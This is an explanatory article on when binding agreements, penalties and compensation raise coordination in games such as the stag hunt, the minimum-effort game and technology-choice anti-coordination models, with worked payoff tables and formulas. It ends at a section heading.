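# Binding agreements in coordination games: when they raise the share of players who coordinate

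## Why players fail to coordinate, and what a binding agreement adds

In a coordination game, several people each make a choice, and all of them gain if their choices fit together. Examples include firms that need a common technical standard and drivers who meet at a crossing. People often fail to coordinate because each has to choose without knowing what the others will do, or because they disagree about which good outcome to aim for. One remedy is a binding agreement, in which the players settle on an outcome before play and either give up the option of departing from it or accept a penalty for departing. Economists and evolutionary game theorists have studied when such agreements raise the share of players who coordinate, and what the agreements cost.

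A game consists of players, each player's available strategies, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A small table can show a game with two players and two strategies each. In the tables below, the rows are the first player's choices, the columns are the second player's, and each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, Van Damme (1994) describes the underlying idea as a self-enforcing outcome, meaning that if it is recommended to the players, none has an incentive to deviate. A coordination game has at least two Nash equilibria, and a player who knows them all may still not know which one the others expect.

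### The stag hunt: one outcome is best, but risky

The stag hunt comes from an example of Rousseau's in which hunters catch a stag only if they all take part, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 0 | 8, 8 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Each player gets more when both hunt stag, so that equilibrium is payoff dominant. But hunting stag is risky, because a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

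If the partner chooses stag with probability p, stag yields 10p on average and hare always yields 8, so stag is the better choice only when p exceeds 0.8. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, gives the general formula for this break-even probability. It is (b − c) / ((a − d) + (b − c)), where a is the payoff when both choose stag, b when both choose hare, c for a player who chooses stag while the partner chooses hare, and d for a player who chooses hare while the partner chooses stag. Here that is 8 / (2 + 8). The term b − c is the loss from choosing stag when the partner chooses hare, and a − d is the loss from choosing hare when the partner chooses stag.

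A strategy is risk dominant if it earns more on average than the other strategy against an opponent who is equally likely to play either one. In the table, stag earns an average of 5 against such an opponent and hare earns 8, so hare is risk dominant although stag is payoff dominant. If a hare were worth only 4, the break-even probability would fall to 0.4 and stag would be both risk dominant and payoff dominant.

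Neither criterion predicts behavior well. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects. In games with the same proportions as the table above, 41% of subjects chose stag in the first round and 13% in the eighth. In the two sets of payoffs that made stag risk dominant, most subjects chose it by the eighth round. Where hare was risk dominant, the eighth-round share choosing stag ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others. A better predictor was the largest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still worth choosing (0.2 in the table). The higher this probability, the more subjects chose stag. Dal Bó and colleagues found the same tendency in a new experiment. They also found that a payment method designed to make subjects neutral toward risk did not change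 behavior, so an ordinary dislike of risk does not seem to explain the failures.

The more likely cause of coordination failure is strategic uncertainty. When a game has several equilibria, players are unsure how the others will respond, even if everyone fully knows the rules and payoffs. This uncertainty grows quickly with the number of players.

### The minimum-effort game: the same problem in a group

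The classic demonstration comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In their minimum-effort game each player picks an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earns, in cents, 20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 times the player's own effort, plus 60. Part of the payoff table looks like this:

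| Own effort | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 130 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | – | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | – | – | 70 |

Any common effort level is an equilibrium. The equilibrium in which everyone chooses 7 is best for every player, and only the fear that somebody will choose less keeps players from reaching it.

The groups had 14 to 16 members, and the experimenters announced each group's minimum effort after every round. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that first-round efforts were widely scattered but then fell fast, and within ten rounds 72% of the subjects had reached effort 1. Weber adds in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the minimum was 1 in all seven groups after the third round. At that minimum, each player could earn at most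 70 cents a round, compared with 130 cents if everyone chose the highest effort.

Confusion about the rules does not explain this. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84% of subjects chose it at once and 96% by the fifth round. Crawford reports that when the cost was restored, 84% had dropped to effort 1 within five rounds. The same subjects did far better in pairs under the same payoffs, with 12 of the 14 fixed pairs reaching the efficient outcome. When subjects changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend, so keeping the same partner mattered as well as the small group size.

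The payoff rule makes high effort riskier in larger groups. Suppose every player chooses either 7 or 1. Effort 7 earns 130 if all the others choose it too and 10 if anyone does not, while effort 1 earns 70 for certain, so 7 has the higher expected payoff when the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. In a pair, the partner must be more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must be about 95% likely to do so. The fifth-round results that Weber collected from several studies follow this pattern. The minimum effort was 7 in 86% of 37 fixed pairs and in 18% of 27 groups of three. No group of six or more had a minimum of 7, and every group of eight or more had a minimum of 1.

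Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, found that groups with close social ties did much better in games of this kind. In an exploratory analysis, they attributed the advantage mainly to members' expectations about one another, and less to how much members cared about one another's earnings.

Players' beliefs about each other can improve without a binding agreement. Weber started with pairs and added players a few at a time, up to 12, letting each newcomer see the group's record. Several of these groups held a minimum above 1, some of them at 7, which none of the groups that started with 12 players managed. In Kuhle's model, two hunters see noisy signals of each other's preparations, and either can call off the hunt. If the signals are accurate, delay reduces payoffs only slightly and players make occasional small errors,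 they hunt stag with a probability close to one, even where hare is risk dominant. These remedies need time or visible preparations, so a binding agreement is most useful where players have neither.

### Players who want different outcomes, or different roles

Players in the stag hunt agree on the best outcome, but players in the battle of the sexes do not. The second game is named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments.

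| | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Match | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

Both players going to the concert is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the match. The first player prefers the concert and the second the match, so neither outcome is payoff dominant. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) treat games of this form as the simplest cases of tacit bargaining. In a third equilibrium, each player goes to their own favorite 60% of the time, and the two meet on only 48% of evenings. Each then earns 2.4 on average, which is less than the 4 that either would get from meeting at the other's favorite.

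Anti-coordination games are coordination games whose good outcomes need the players to choose differently. Crawford's example is a pair of drivers approaching an intersection on different roads:

| | Go | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stop | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here the players fail to coordinate because they have no way to tell their roles apart, even though they have no conflict of interest and no risky option. In a large population of drivers who meet at random and learn from experience, half end up going and half stopping, so in half of all meetings both drivers go or both stop. A traffic light that shows one driver green and the other red solves the problem completely without binding anyone, because a driver at a red light who expects the other to go has nothing to gain by going too.

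In anti-coordination games, one role often has a higher payoff than the other. For instance, two firms may do best by investing in different technologies, one of which is more profitable, as in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020). The players then disagree over who takes the worse role, much as players in the battle of the sexes disagree over which outcome to coordinate on.

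### What binding changes

At the intersection, naming an outcome is enough for players to coordinate. In the stag hunt it may not be, because a player can agree to hunt stag and still doubt that the partner will. Cheap talk, meaning free, non-binding messages, eases that doubt somewhat, as Blume and Ortmann (2007) found with groups of nine in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*. A binding agreement also changes the payoffs.

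Suppose both hunters have agreed on stag, and a player who breaks the agreement owes 4 to a partner who kept it. The lone stag hunter now gets 4 instead of 0, and the player who broke the agreement gets 4 instead of 8. The penalty therefore compensates the player who keeps the agreement and makes hare less attractive to a player who might break it. Stag becomes worth choosing once the partner is 40% likely to keep the agreement, down from 80%. With a penalty of δ, the threshold in this table is (8 − δ) / 10, which reaches zero at δ = 8. A penalty well below 8 is enough to make stag risk dominant.

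*Bidding with money or action plans?* (Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia, 2016) shows the effect of binding commitment in an experiment with the minimum-effort game. There were more candidates than places, which went to those who proposed the highest efforts. Play consistently reached the efficient outcome when the winners had to carry out their proposals, but only some groups reached it when the winners could revise them. Both versions used the same contest for places, so the difference suggests that the commitment improved coordination. Most real deals lack such a contest, however, and the players cannot count on others being eager to replace them.

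The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag earns 12 instead of 8. Hare is then the better choice whatever the partner does. A player who is certain that the partner will keep an agreement to hunt stag gains 2 by breaking it, whereas in the original game breaking it loses 2. Enforcement in a dilemma therefore has to overcome a temptation that remains even when players fully trust each other, while in a coordination game it only has to make trust reasonable. Ogbo and colleagues expect players who accept a deal intending to break it to do worse in coordination games than in dilemmas, because they gain nothing by breaking a deal that their partner keeps.

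Some of the evidence on deals, however, comes from prisoner's dilemmas and from public goods games, the many-player version, in which each member does best by leaving the contributions to others. This evidence is labelled "dilemma" below. It is useful for judging enforcement, which is harder in a dilemma than in a coordination game. It is much less useful for understanding how players choose among several good outcomes, because mutual cooperation is the only outcome worth agreeing on in a dilemma.

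### The parts of a deal, and three measures of success

A deal has several parts, and a weakness in any of them can undo it:

- a proposal, which names the outcome and, where roles differ, who takes which;
- acceptance, which separates acceptors (players who agree but never offer deals themselves) from refusers;
- the arranging cost, ε, which the proposer pays to set up the deal whether or not anyone keeps it;
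- compensation, θ, which the player in the better role pays to the one in the worse role;
- the breach penalty, δ, which a player who accepted and then broke the deal owes to the partner who kept it;
- in groups, a signing rule, which fixes how many members must sign before the deal takes effect;
- timing, since players can bind themselves all at once or bit by bit while they watch one another.

A deal is fair when its compensation leaves everyone who keeps it with the same payoff after subtracting the arranging cost. Stag hunters who share the stag equally need no compensation, and a deal that removes the option to deviate needs no penalty.

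Whether a deal has worked depends on the measure, and studies use different measures that can give different answers. The coordination rate is the share of pairs, groups or players that end in a coordinated outcome. In games like the stag hunt, where both players hunting hare is also an equilibrium, this rate depends on whether a study counts any matching choice or only the efficient one. Studies also measure the share of players who make deals, which can be high even when coordination is poor, if players sign and then break their word. Players who already trust one another may coordinate very well but make few deals, because they see no reason to pay ε.

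Average payoff is the third measure, and better coordination need not raise it. Suppose a deal gets two players to hunt stag instead of hare, and each gains 2. If arranging the deal costs them 5 in total, they coordinate on the better outcome but end up poorer. When Sherstyuk and colleagues auctioned places in the minimum-effort game for money, efforts were higher than under random allocation, but bidders overpaid and the winners lost money. Even without such a fee, players who coordinate can fall short of the highest payoff. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2026) had over 600 subjects play a repeated stag hunt in pairs, with the option of paying to raise the value of the joint task. Most pairs coordinated on that task, but only 43% reached full efficiency, largely because they invested too little in it.

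## A deal between two players, step by step

Two firms selling in the same market must each choose a technology, and they do best by choosing different ones. Ogbo and colleagues use this anti-coordination problem to follow a deal from the first offer to the final payment and to find out when firms that offer deals do better than firms that don't.

Technology H has a high benefit and technology L a lower one. If the firms choose differently, each gets the full benefit of its own technology. If they choose alike, they compete for the same customers, and each gets only a fraction α of the benefit. A small α therefore means fierce competition and a strong reason to differ. With benefits b_H and b_L and investment costs c_H and c_L, a firm earns

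- a = αb_H − c_H when both firms choose H;
- b = b_H − c_H when it chooses H and the other firm chooses L;
- c = b_L − c_L when it chooses L and the other firm chooses H;
- d = αb_L − c_L when both firms choose L.

The model assumes that b is greater than c, so each firm would rather be the one with H. Suppose that b_H is 3, b_L is 2, both costs are 1 and α is 0.5:

| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 1 |
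| L | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both outcomes in which the firms choose different markets are equilibria, because a firm that switched would share a market and earn less. Together the firms earn 3 when they choose differently, 1 when both choose H and nothing when both choose L. The difficulty is deciding which firm takes L and earns 1 while the other earns 2.

### From proposal to settlement

To propose a deal, one firm offers to take H if its partner takes L, or the other way round. The offer includes a compensation θ, which the firm with H will pay to the firm with L. If the partner accepts, the proposer pays the arranging cost ε. If the partner refuses, the proposer pays nothing and chooses H.

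Next, both firms choose their technologies. The proposer always does what it promised, but the acceptor might not. At settlement, an acceptor that kept the deal pays or receives the compensation, depending on its role. An acceptor that broke the deal pays the proposer the breach penalty δ, and neither firm pays compensation.

Suppose that ε = 0.2, θ = 0.4 and δ = 1 in the table above, and that the proposer takes H. If the partner keeps the deal, the proposer earns 2 from the market and pays 0.2 and 0.4, while the partner earns 1 and receives 0.4, so each ends with 1.4. If the partner breaks the deal by choosing H, each firm earns only 0.5 from the market. The partner ends with −0.5 after paying the penalty, and the proposer ends with 1.3, only 0.1 less than if the partner had kept the deal.

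A firm's strategy covers every one of these steps. The model has eight strategies:

| Strategy | Offers a deal? | Reply to an offer | Choice without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP | Yes, taking H itself | Accepts and keeps | H |
| LP | Yes, taking L itself | Accepts and keeps | H |
| HC | No | Accepts and keeps | H |
| LC | No | Accepts and keeps | L |
| HN | No | Refuses | H |
| LN | No | Refuses | L |
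| HF | No | Accepts and breaks | H |
| LF | No | Accepts and breaks | L |

HP and LP are the proposers, HC and LC the honest acceptors, and HN and LN the refusers. HF and LF are fake committers, which accept a deal and then choose the opposite of what they agreed. When two proposers meet, only one has to arrange the deal, so each pays ε/2 on average. Ogbo and colleagues leave out firms that propose a deal and then break it themselves, because such firms would always do worse than similar firms that never propose and so avoid the arranging cost.

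Under these rules, a proposer loses nothing when its offer is refused, which favors proposers. In practice, a firm may have to pay lawyers or negotiators before it knows whether a partner will accept, and it would then fall behind while most of its partners refused.

### The compensation that makes a deal fair

Without compensation, the firm with L would earn less than its partner under every deal, and few firms would agree to take that role. A fair deal removes this difference. If the proposer takes H, it ends with b − ε − θ and its partner with c + θ. Setting the two equal gives

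θ = (b − c − ε) / 2.

If the proposer takes L instead, it receives the compensation and ends with c − ε + θ, while its partner keeps b − θ. The fair compensation is then (b − c + ε) / 2. This is larger by exactly ε, because the payment now has to reimburse half of the proposer's cost rather than have half of it deducted. Under either version, each firm ends with

F = (b + c − ε) / 2.

The two firms thus pool what they earn by choosing differently, subtract the cost of the deal and split the rest equally. In the example with ε = 0.2, the compensation is 0.4 when the proposer takes H and 0.6 when it takes L, and each firm gets 1.4 in either case.

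Equal payoffs also keep firms proposing deals. If honest acceptors earned more from deals than the firms that proposed them, other firms would copy the acceptors until nobody was left to make an offer. Ogbo and colleagues also study unequal compensation, but their main results use fair deals.

### How strategies spread by imitation

The firms in this model do not calculate which strategy is best. They copy one another, as is usual in evolutionary game theory. Every firm in a population meets every other, and its average payoff measures its success. From time to time a firm compares itself with another and may take over the other's strategy. If it earns f_A and the other earns f_B, it does so with probability

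1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, use the same method with 100 firms and β = 0.1 in most of their simulations. At that value a firm copies another that earns 1 more with a probability of 52.5%, and one that earns 1 less with a probability of 47.5%. The bias is slight, but it adds up over many comparisons.

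Very rarely, a firm tries a strategy at random. In this method, these mutations are assumed to be so rare that a new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before another one appears. The whole population therefore uses the same strategy nearly all the time and occasionally switches to another. A strategy's share in the results is the long-run fraction of time that the whole population uses it.

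In a contest between HP and HN, let b_H = 6, α = 0.5 and ε = 1, with b_L still 2 and both costs 1. Then a = 2, b = 5, c = 1 and d = 0, and a fair deal gives each firm 2.5. Refusers (HN) always earn 2, because everyone they meet chooses H. Proposers (HP) earn 2 against refusers and 2.5 against one another.

A single proposer among 99 refusers has no advantage, because nobody will make a deal with it. If chance adds a few more proposers, they gain from meeting each other. In a population of 100 with β = 0.1, a single proposer has about a 1.8% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 1% for a mutant whose payoffs are the same as everyone else's. A single refuser has only about a 0.16% chance of taking over a population of proposers. If these were the only two strategies, the population would consist entirely of proposers 92% of the time.

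### When proposers win

In a large population, strategy A takes over from strategy B more easily than B takes over from A if A's payoffs against A and against B add up to more than B's payoffs against the same two. This is the same test of risk dominance as in the stag hunt. For fair deals, HP passes the test against each of the strategies that do not break deals when

- against HN: F + a > a + a;
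- against HC: F + F > F + a;
- against LC: F + F > F + d;
- against LN: F + b > c + d.

The comparisons with HN and HC both reduce to F > a, and the one with LC reduces to F > d. The comparison with LN adds no further requirement once F exceeds d, because b is greater than c. LP has the same payoffs as HP against all four strategies, so the same conditions apply to it. Replacing F by (b + c − ε) / 2 gives the main condition for deals to spread:

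ε < b + c − 2·max(a, d).

Each firm in a deal must end up with more than it would get if everyone chose the same technology, even the better one. The penalty δ must also be large enough to keep out the fake committers.

If the two technologies cost the same, a is at least as large as d, and only the comparison with a matters. Since a depends on α, the condition then becomes a limit on α:

α < (b_H + b_L − ε) / (2b_H).

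For b_H = 6 and b_L = 2, this is (8 − ε) / 12, which gives the values Ogbo and colleagues report. For b_H = 3, it is (5 − ε) / 6.

| Arranging cost ε | Limit on α when b_H = 6 | Limit on α when b_H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deals spread more easily when competition is fierce, because firms then lose most by choosing the same technology. A higher arranging cost makes the limit stricter. A larger b_H also makes it stricter if ε is below b_L, because sharing the market for a very good technology can then be almost as profitable as having one firm settle for L.

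The limit is a tipping point at which neither side has an advantage, and deals do not vanish as soon as the cost passes it. In the contest between HP and HN with b_H = 6 and α = 0.5, the limit on ε is 2. The population consists of proposers for the following shares of the time:

| ε | Time spent as all proposers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 8% |

A higher β makes the change more abrupt but does not move the tipping point. Ogbo and colleagues likewise found that their results held for different strengths of imitation.

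### What the simulations found

The simulations by Ogbo and colleagues followed the same pattern when they included all eight strategies. HP and LP were the most common strategies when competition was fierce and deals cost little. When α or ε was too high, strategies of choosing H and never offering a deal replaced them.

Without proposers, it makes no difference whether those firms would accept or refuse a deal. HC firms would accept one, but in a population of only HC firms, nobody offers a deal, so every firm chooses H and the coordination rate is zero. In a population of proposers, every pair makes a deal and keeps it, so the coordination rate is 100%.

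In the simulations, the option of making deals also raised the average payoff where competition was strong enough to justify the cost of a deal. It lowered the average at α = 0.7 with b_H = 6, and at α = 0.9 with b_H = 3.

The payoffs explain both reversals. At α = 0.7 and b_H = 6, two firms that both choose H earn 3.2 each, or 6.4 together, while two firms that differ earn 6 together. At α = 0.9 and b_H = 3, the totals are 3.4 and 3. Even a free deal would make the firms poorer here, although it would succeed in getting them to choose different technologies. The coordination rate is therefore a poor guide to success in such a market.

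Imitation does not fully remove such deals when payoffs guide it only weakly, because chance occasionally brings the proposers back. In the contest between HP and HN at α = 0.7 and b_H = 6, the population would still be all proposers about 23% of the time if a deal cost 0.1, and 3% of the time if it cost 1. Lower-cost deals reduce the average payoff more than higher-cost ones in this case because, although each does less harm, the firms go on making them for much longer.

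### Where choosing differently stops being an equilibrium

All three limits for b_H = 6 lie in a range where the game is no longer a coordination game. For the two ways of choosing differently to be equilibria, the firm with L must have no reason to switch to H, so c must be greater than a. When the technologies cost the same, this means that α must be below b_L / b_H, which is 1/3 for b_H = 6 and 2/3 for b_H = 3. At b_H = 6 and α = 0.5 the payoffs are:

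| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| L | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

A firm that chooses H instead of L earns 2 instead of 1 if the other firm chooses H, and 5 instead of 0 if the other chooses L. H is better either way, so the only equilibrium is for both firms to choose it. Together they would earn more if one chose H and the other L (6 instead of 4), so a deal can make both better off. But the firms no longer face uncertainty about which equilibrium to expect. Their problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that they do best by taking different roles and sharing the proceeds.

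So for α between 1/3 and the published limits, the result is evidence about deals in a kind of dilemma. Below 1/3, where the game is a coordination game, a is less than 1 and the main condition allows any ε up to at least 4. That is two thirds of everything the two firms can earn together, so the condition would hardly ever rule out a deal. The game with b_H = 3 is a better test because it remains a coordination game up to α = 2/3, and the limit of 0.5 for ε = 2 lies inside that range.

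Binding contributes less where choosing differently is an equilibrium. The firms could toss a coin in public to decide who takes H, and the result would need no enforcement, like the traffic light at the intersection. With b_H = 3 and α = 0.5, each firm would earn 1.5 on average without any compensation or penalty, which is more than any deal with a positive arranging cost can give both of them. The deal still has the advantage of giving the firms equal payoffs every time, whereas the coin toss leaves one with 2 and the other with 1.

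With b_H = 6 and α = 0.5, a coin toss would fail because the firm that lost the toss would earn more by choosing H anyway. Under a fair deal with ε = 1, that firm earns 2.5 by taking L and collecting 1.5 in compensation, compared with 2, before any penalty, for choosing H and sharing the market. The firm must be able to rely on receiving the money, so the promise to pay is the part of the deal that most needs to be binding.

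### What firms manage without a deal

The evolutionary method has a second problem, which affects the comparison between having deals and not having them. The method counts only uniform populations, so without deals either all the firms choose H or all of them choose L. Paired firms then never choose different technologies, and the coordination rate without deals is zero by construction. In an anti-coordination game, however, imitation tends to produce a mixture, because the rarer technology becomes more profitable.

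Take b_H = 3 and α = 0.5 again, and let a share q of the firms choose H. A firm that chooses H earns 0.5q + 2(1 − q) on average, and a firm that chooses L earns q. These payoffs are equal when q is 0.8. L is more profitable and spreads when more than 80% of firms choose H, and H spreads when fewer do. At this mixed equilibrium, two firms that meet at random have chosen differently with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, so the coordination rate is 32%. Every firm earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 in a population where all choose H.

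A fair deal gives each firm (3 − ε) / 2, which is more than the 0.8 it earns without a deal only if ε is below 1.4. The main condition, which compares the deal with a population choosing H throughout, holds for any ε below 2. A deal that costs 1.6, for example, meets the condition, but it would lower each firm's earnings from 0.8 to 0.7 even though it would raise coordination from 32% to 100%.

The gap between the two limits depends on how fierce competition is. For b_H = 3, the average payoff in the mixed equilibrium works out at (1 + 6α) / 5, which gives these figures:

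| α | Share choosing H | Coordination rate without deals | Average payoff without deals | Highest ε that improves on the mixture | Highest ε under the main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69% | 43% | 0.56 | 1.88 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 32% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 18% | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.4 |

The main condition allows deals most easily where competition is fiercest, because a population in which everyone chooses H does especially badly there, while a mixed population does not. The two limits meet at α = 2/3, where H takes over completely and the game stops being a coordination game. After the correction, deals still raise both coordination and payoffs when the arranging cost is low, and fiercer competition still leaves room for a higher arranging cost.

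The uniform populations are more misleading when there are more firms or imitation is stronger. With 100 firms and β = 0.1, the pull toward the 80% mixture is weak, and chance can eliminate the minority with L fairly easily. With many more firms or stronger imitation, the mixture lasts far longer, and it becomes unrealistic to assume that one strategy takes over before the next mutation. Ogbo and colleagues cite research showing that the method remains accurate when mutations are not extremely rare. That is less reassuring for a game in which each strategy does best when it is in the minority, because both strategies persist in such a game.

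An expensive deal also gives the firm that is supposed to take L a reason to refuse. When ε is greater than b − c and the proposer takes H, fair compensation is negative, so the firm with L would have to pay its better-placed partner. With b_H = 3, this happens once ε exceeds 1. The firm would do better to refuse and choose L, because the proposer responds to a refusal by choosing H. It would then earn 1, and the two firms would have coordinated without paying for a deal. Some refusers could therefore persist among the proposers even at costs between 1 and 1.4, where deals still improve on the mixture.

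### Outside arrangers and networks of firms

In the 2025 model of Ogbo and colleagues, a third party arranges the deals and the two firms that join share the cost. Each firm in a pair that keeps the deal still earns (b + c − ε) / 2. The more important change is in how a firm can cheat. In the earlier model, a fake committer does the opposite of what it agreed to, so a firm assigned H chooses L. In the 2025 model, a firm can choose H as agreed but keep the compensation it owes.

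A firm can gain by withholding the compensation even in a real coordination game. With b_H = 3 and ε = 1, two honest firms earn 1 each. A firm that takes H and withholds the compensation earns 1.5 and leaves its partner with 0.5, unless someone punishes it or rewards firms that pay. Neither firm would gain by changing technology, but the firm that owes compensation gains by not paying it. A deal that needs compensation therefore needs enforcement, even when the firms would stick to the agreed technologies without it.

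The simulations in the 2025 paper added a budget for such rewards or punishments, but coordination still fell as α rose. In the game with b_H = 3, ε = 1 and rewards for keeping deals, coordination stayed high until α reached about 0.7. That is close to the earlier model's limit of 0.667, although the rewards make the two figures only loosely comparable.

In both models, any firm can meet any other, but real firms deal mostly with a limited set of competitors and partners. Ogbo, Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and Han studied networks of technology firms in *Shake on it* (2022). Ogbo's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment* (2023), reports results for two kinds of network. In a square lattice, firms sit on a grid and interact with their immediate neighbors. In a scale-free network, most firms have few connections and a small number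 of hubs have very many.

Deals raised coordination and average payoffs in these networks, especially when competition was fierce and the benefit of coordinating justified the cost of arranging a deal. Without deals, firms in scale-free networks coordinated and earned slightly more than firms on a lattice. With deals, average payoffs were similar in both when competition was fierce, and slightly lower in scale-free networks when it was weak. Ogbo concludes that the shape of the network made little difference overall.

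The network results partly address the objection about uniform populations. In a network, some firms can choose H while others choose L. The thesis finds that the level of coordination without deals differed between the two kinds of network, so it cannot have been zero in both, and deals still raised coordination above that level.

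## When players want different outcomes: binding yourself and paying compensation

A player can still bind itself if its partner won't sign an agreement. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up options can strengthen a player's position, because the other side then has to adapt. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, give the examples of a general who burns the bridge behind the troops and firms that fix their production capacity in advance.

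The argument is easiest to follow in a battle of the sexes with a sharper conflict than before. A music fan (rows) and a football fan (columns) have these payoffs:

| | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Match | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each fan goes to their own favorite event 75% of the time. They meet on 37.5% of evenings and earn 0.75 each on average. Now suppose the music fan makes it impossible for themselves to attend the match, and the football fan sees this. The football fan goes to the concert, since that earns them 1 and the match would earn them nothing. The music fan earns 3. Both therefore earn more than in the mixed equilibrium because the music fan gave up an option.

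A commitment works only if the partner can observe it reliably. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), Bagwell found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. For example, a football fan who firmly expects the music fan to be at the match will treat a sign to the contrary as a mistake and go to the match anyway. Knowing this, the music fan does best to go there too. A commitment that the partner can verify with certainty avoids this problem.

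### When both players bind themselves

The course notes *Strategic moves and commitment* illustrate one-sided commitment with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. Likewise, if both members of the couple bind themselves to their own favorite, they never meet.

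Suppose each player independently manages to bind itself to its favorite with probability p, and both learn the result before they choose where to go. Exactly one succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), and the other then follows. Neither succeeds with probability (1 − p)², and they fall back on the mixed equilibrium. The coordination rate is therefore

2p(1 − p) + 0.375(1 − p)².

| Chance p of binding oneself | Coordination rate | Average payoff per player |
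|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 1.12 |
| 0.38 | 62% | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.19 |
| 0.77 | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The couple meets most often when p = 5/13 (about 0.38). When p is above 10/13 (about 0.77), they meet less often than they would if neither could bind themselves. Average payoff rises and falls with coordination here because every meeting gives the two players a total of 4.

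If binding is free and each player decides whether to do it, the decision is itself a game:

| | Bind | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bind | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wait | 1, 3 | 0.75, 0.75 |

This is an anti-coordination game. The players coordinate if one binds and the other waits, but they disagree about who should bind, just as they disagreed about the evening. If nothing tells them apart, each binds with probability 9/13, or 69%. They then coordinate 46% of the time, only a little more than the original 37.5%, and each earns 0.92 on average. They bind too often because neither considers the harm to the other.

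Making it costly to bind oneself would reduce the clashes. At a cost of 1, each player binds with probability 5/13, which maximizes coordination. The players then meet more often but earn less, averaging only 0.85 after the cost.

All of this assumes the players bind themselves at the same time. If one player can visibly bind themselves before the other, the clash disappears, although players facing a deadline may then race to be first.

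### Giving up some options and keeping others

A general who burns a bridge rules out retreat but can still decide how to fight. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies such partial commitments in two-stage games, where players first commit to a subset of their strategies and then choose among them. The paper characterizes the equilibrium payoffs of these games. It also shows that commitment can lead to efficient play in finitely repeated games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

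Partial commitment adds nothing for the couple, because with only two actions, ruling out one means committing fully to the other. Partial commitment matters when players choose from a range. Bade and colleagues analyzed two-player games in which each player picks a number from an interval, has a single best reply to every choice by the other, and does worse the further it moves from that reply. They proved that any outcome the players can reach by ruling out actions can also be reached if one player fixes a single action and the other rules out everything on one side of its best reply to that action.

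Tax competition, which is also their application, shows how this works. Suppose two countries each choose a tax level between 0 and 2, and a country with tax t earns t(1 + s − t) when the other country's tax is s. Its best reply is (1 + s) / 2. Without commitments, both countries choose 1 and earn 1, although they would earn 2 each if both chose 2. Now suppose country A commits to 1.2 and country B commits never to go above 1.1, its best reply to 1.2. Country A then earns 1.08 and country B earns 1.21. A has no reason to choose a lower tax, because B would then lower its own, and no reason to choose a higher one, because B's commitment prevents it from raising its tax in response.

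Both countries gain, but they remain far from 2. Bade and colleagues found that commitments of this kind almost never reach an efficient outcome. The published version, *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009), also shows that in some games both players can do better than in any equilibrium of the original game.

In coordination games, every equilibrium in definite actions remains an equilibrium outcome when both players can commit. If each player commits to its part of an equilibrium, the other can do no better than to play the matching part. Mutual commitment therefore adds possible outcomes but does not help the players choose among them. Extra rounds of commitment make no difference in this model, in which only the final actions affect payoffs.

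Players can also randomize over what they commit to. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) gives an example where this makes both players better off than in any equilibrium with definite commitments. It works badly for the couple, who get 0.92 each, while a pair that always met would average 2.

### Commitments that depend on the partner's commitment

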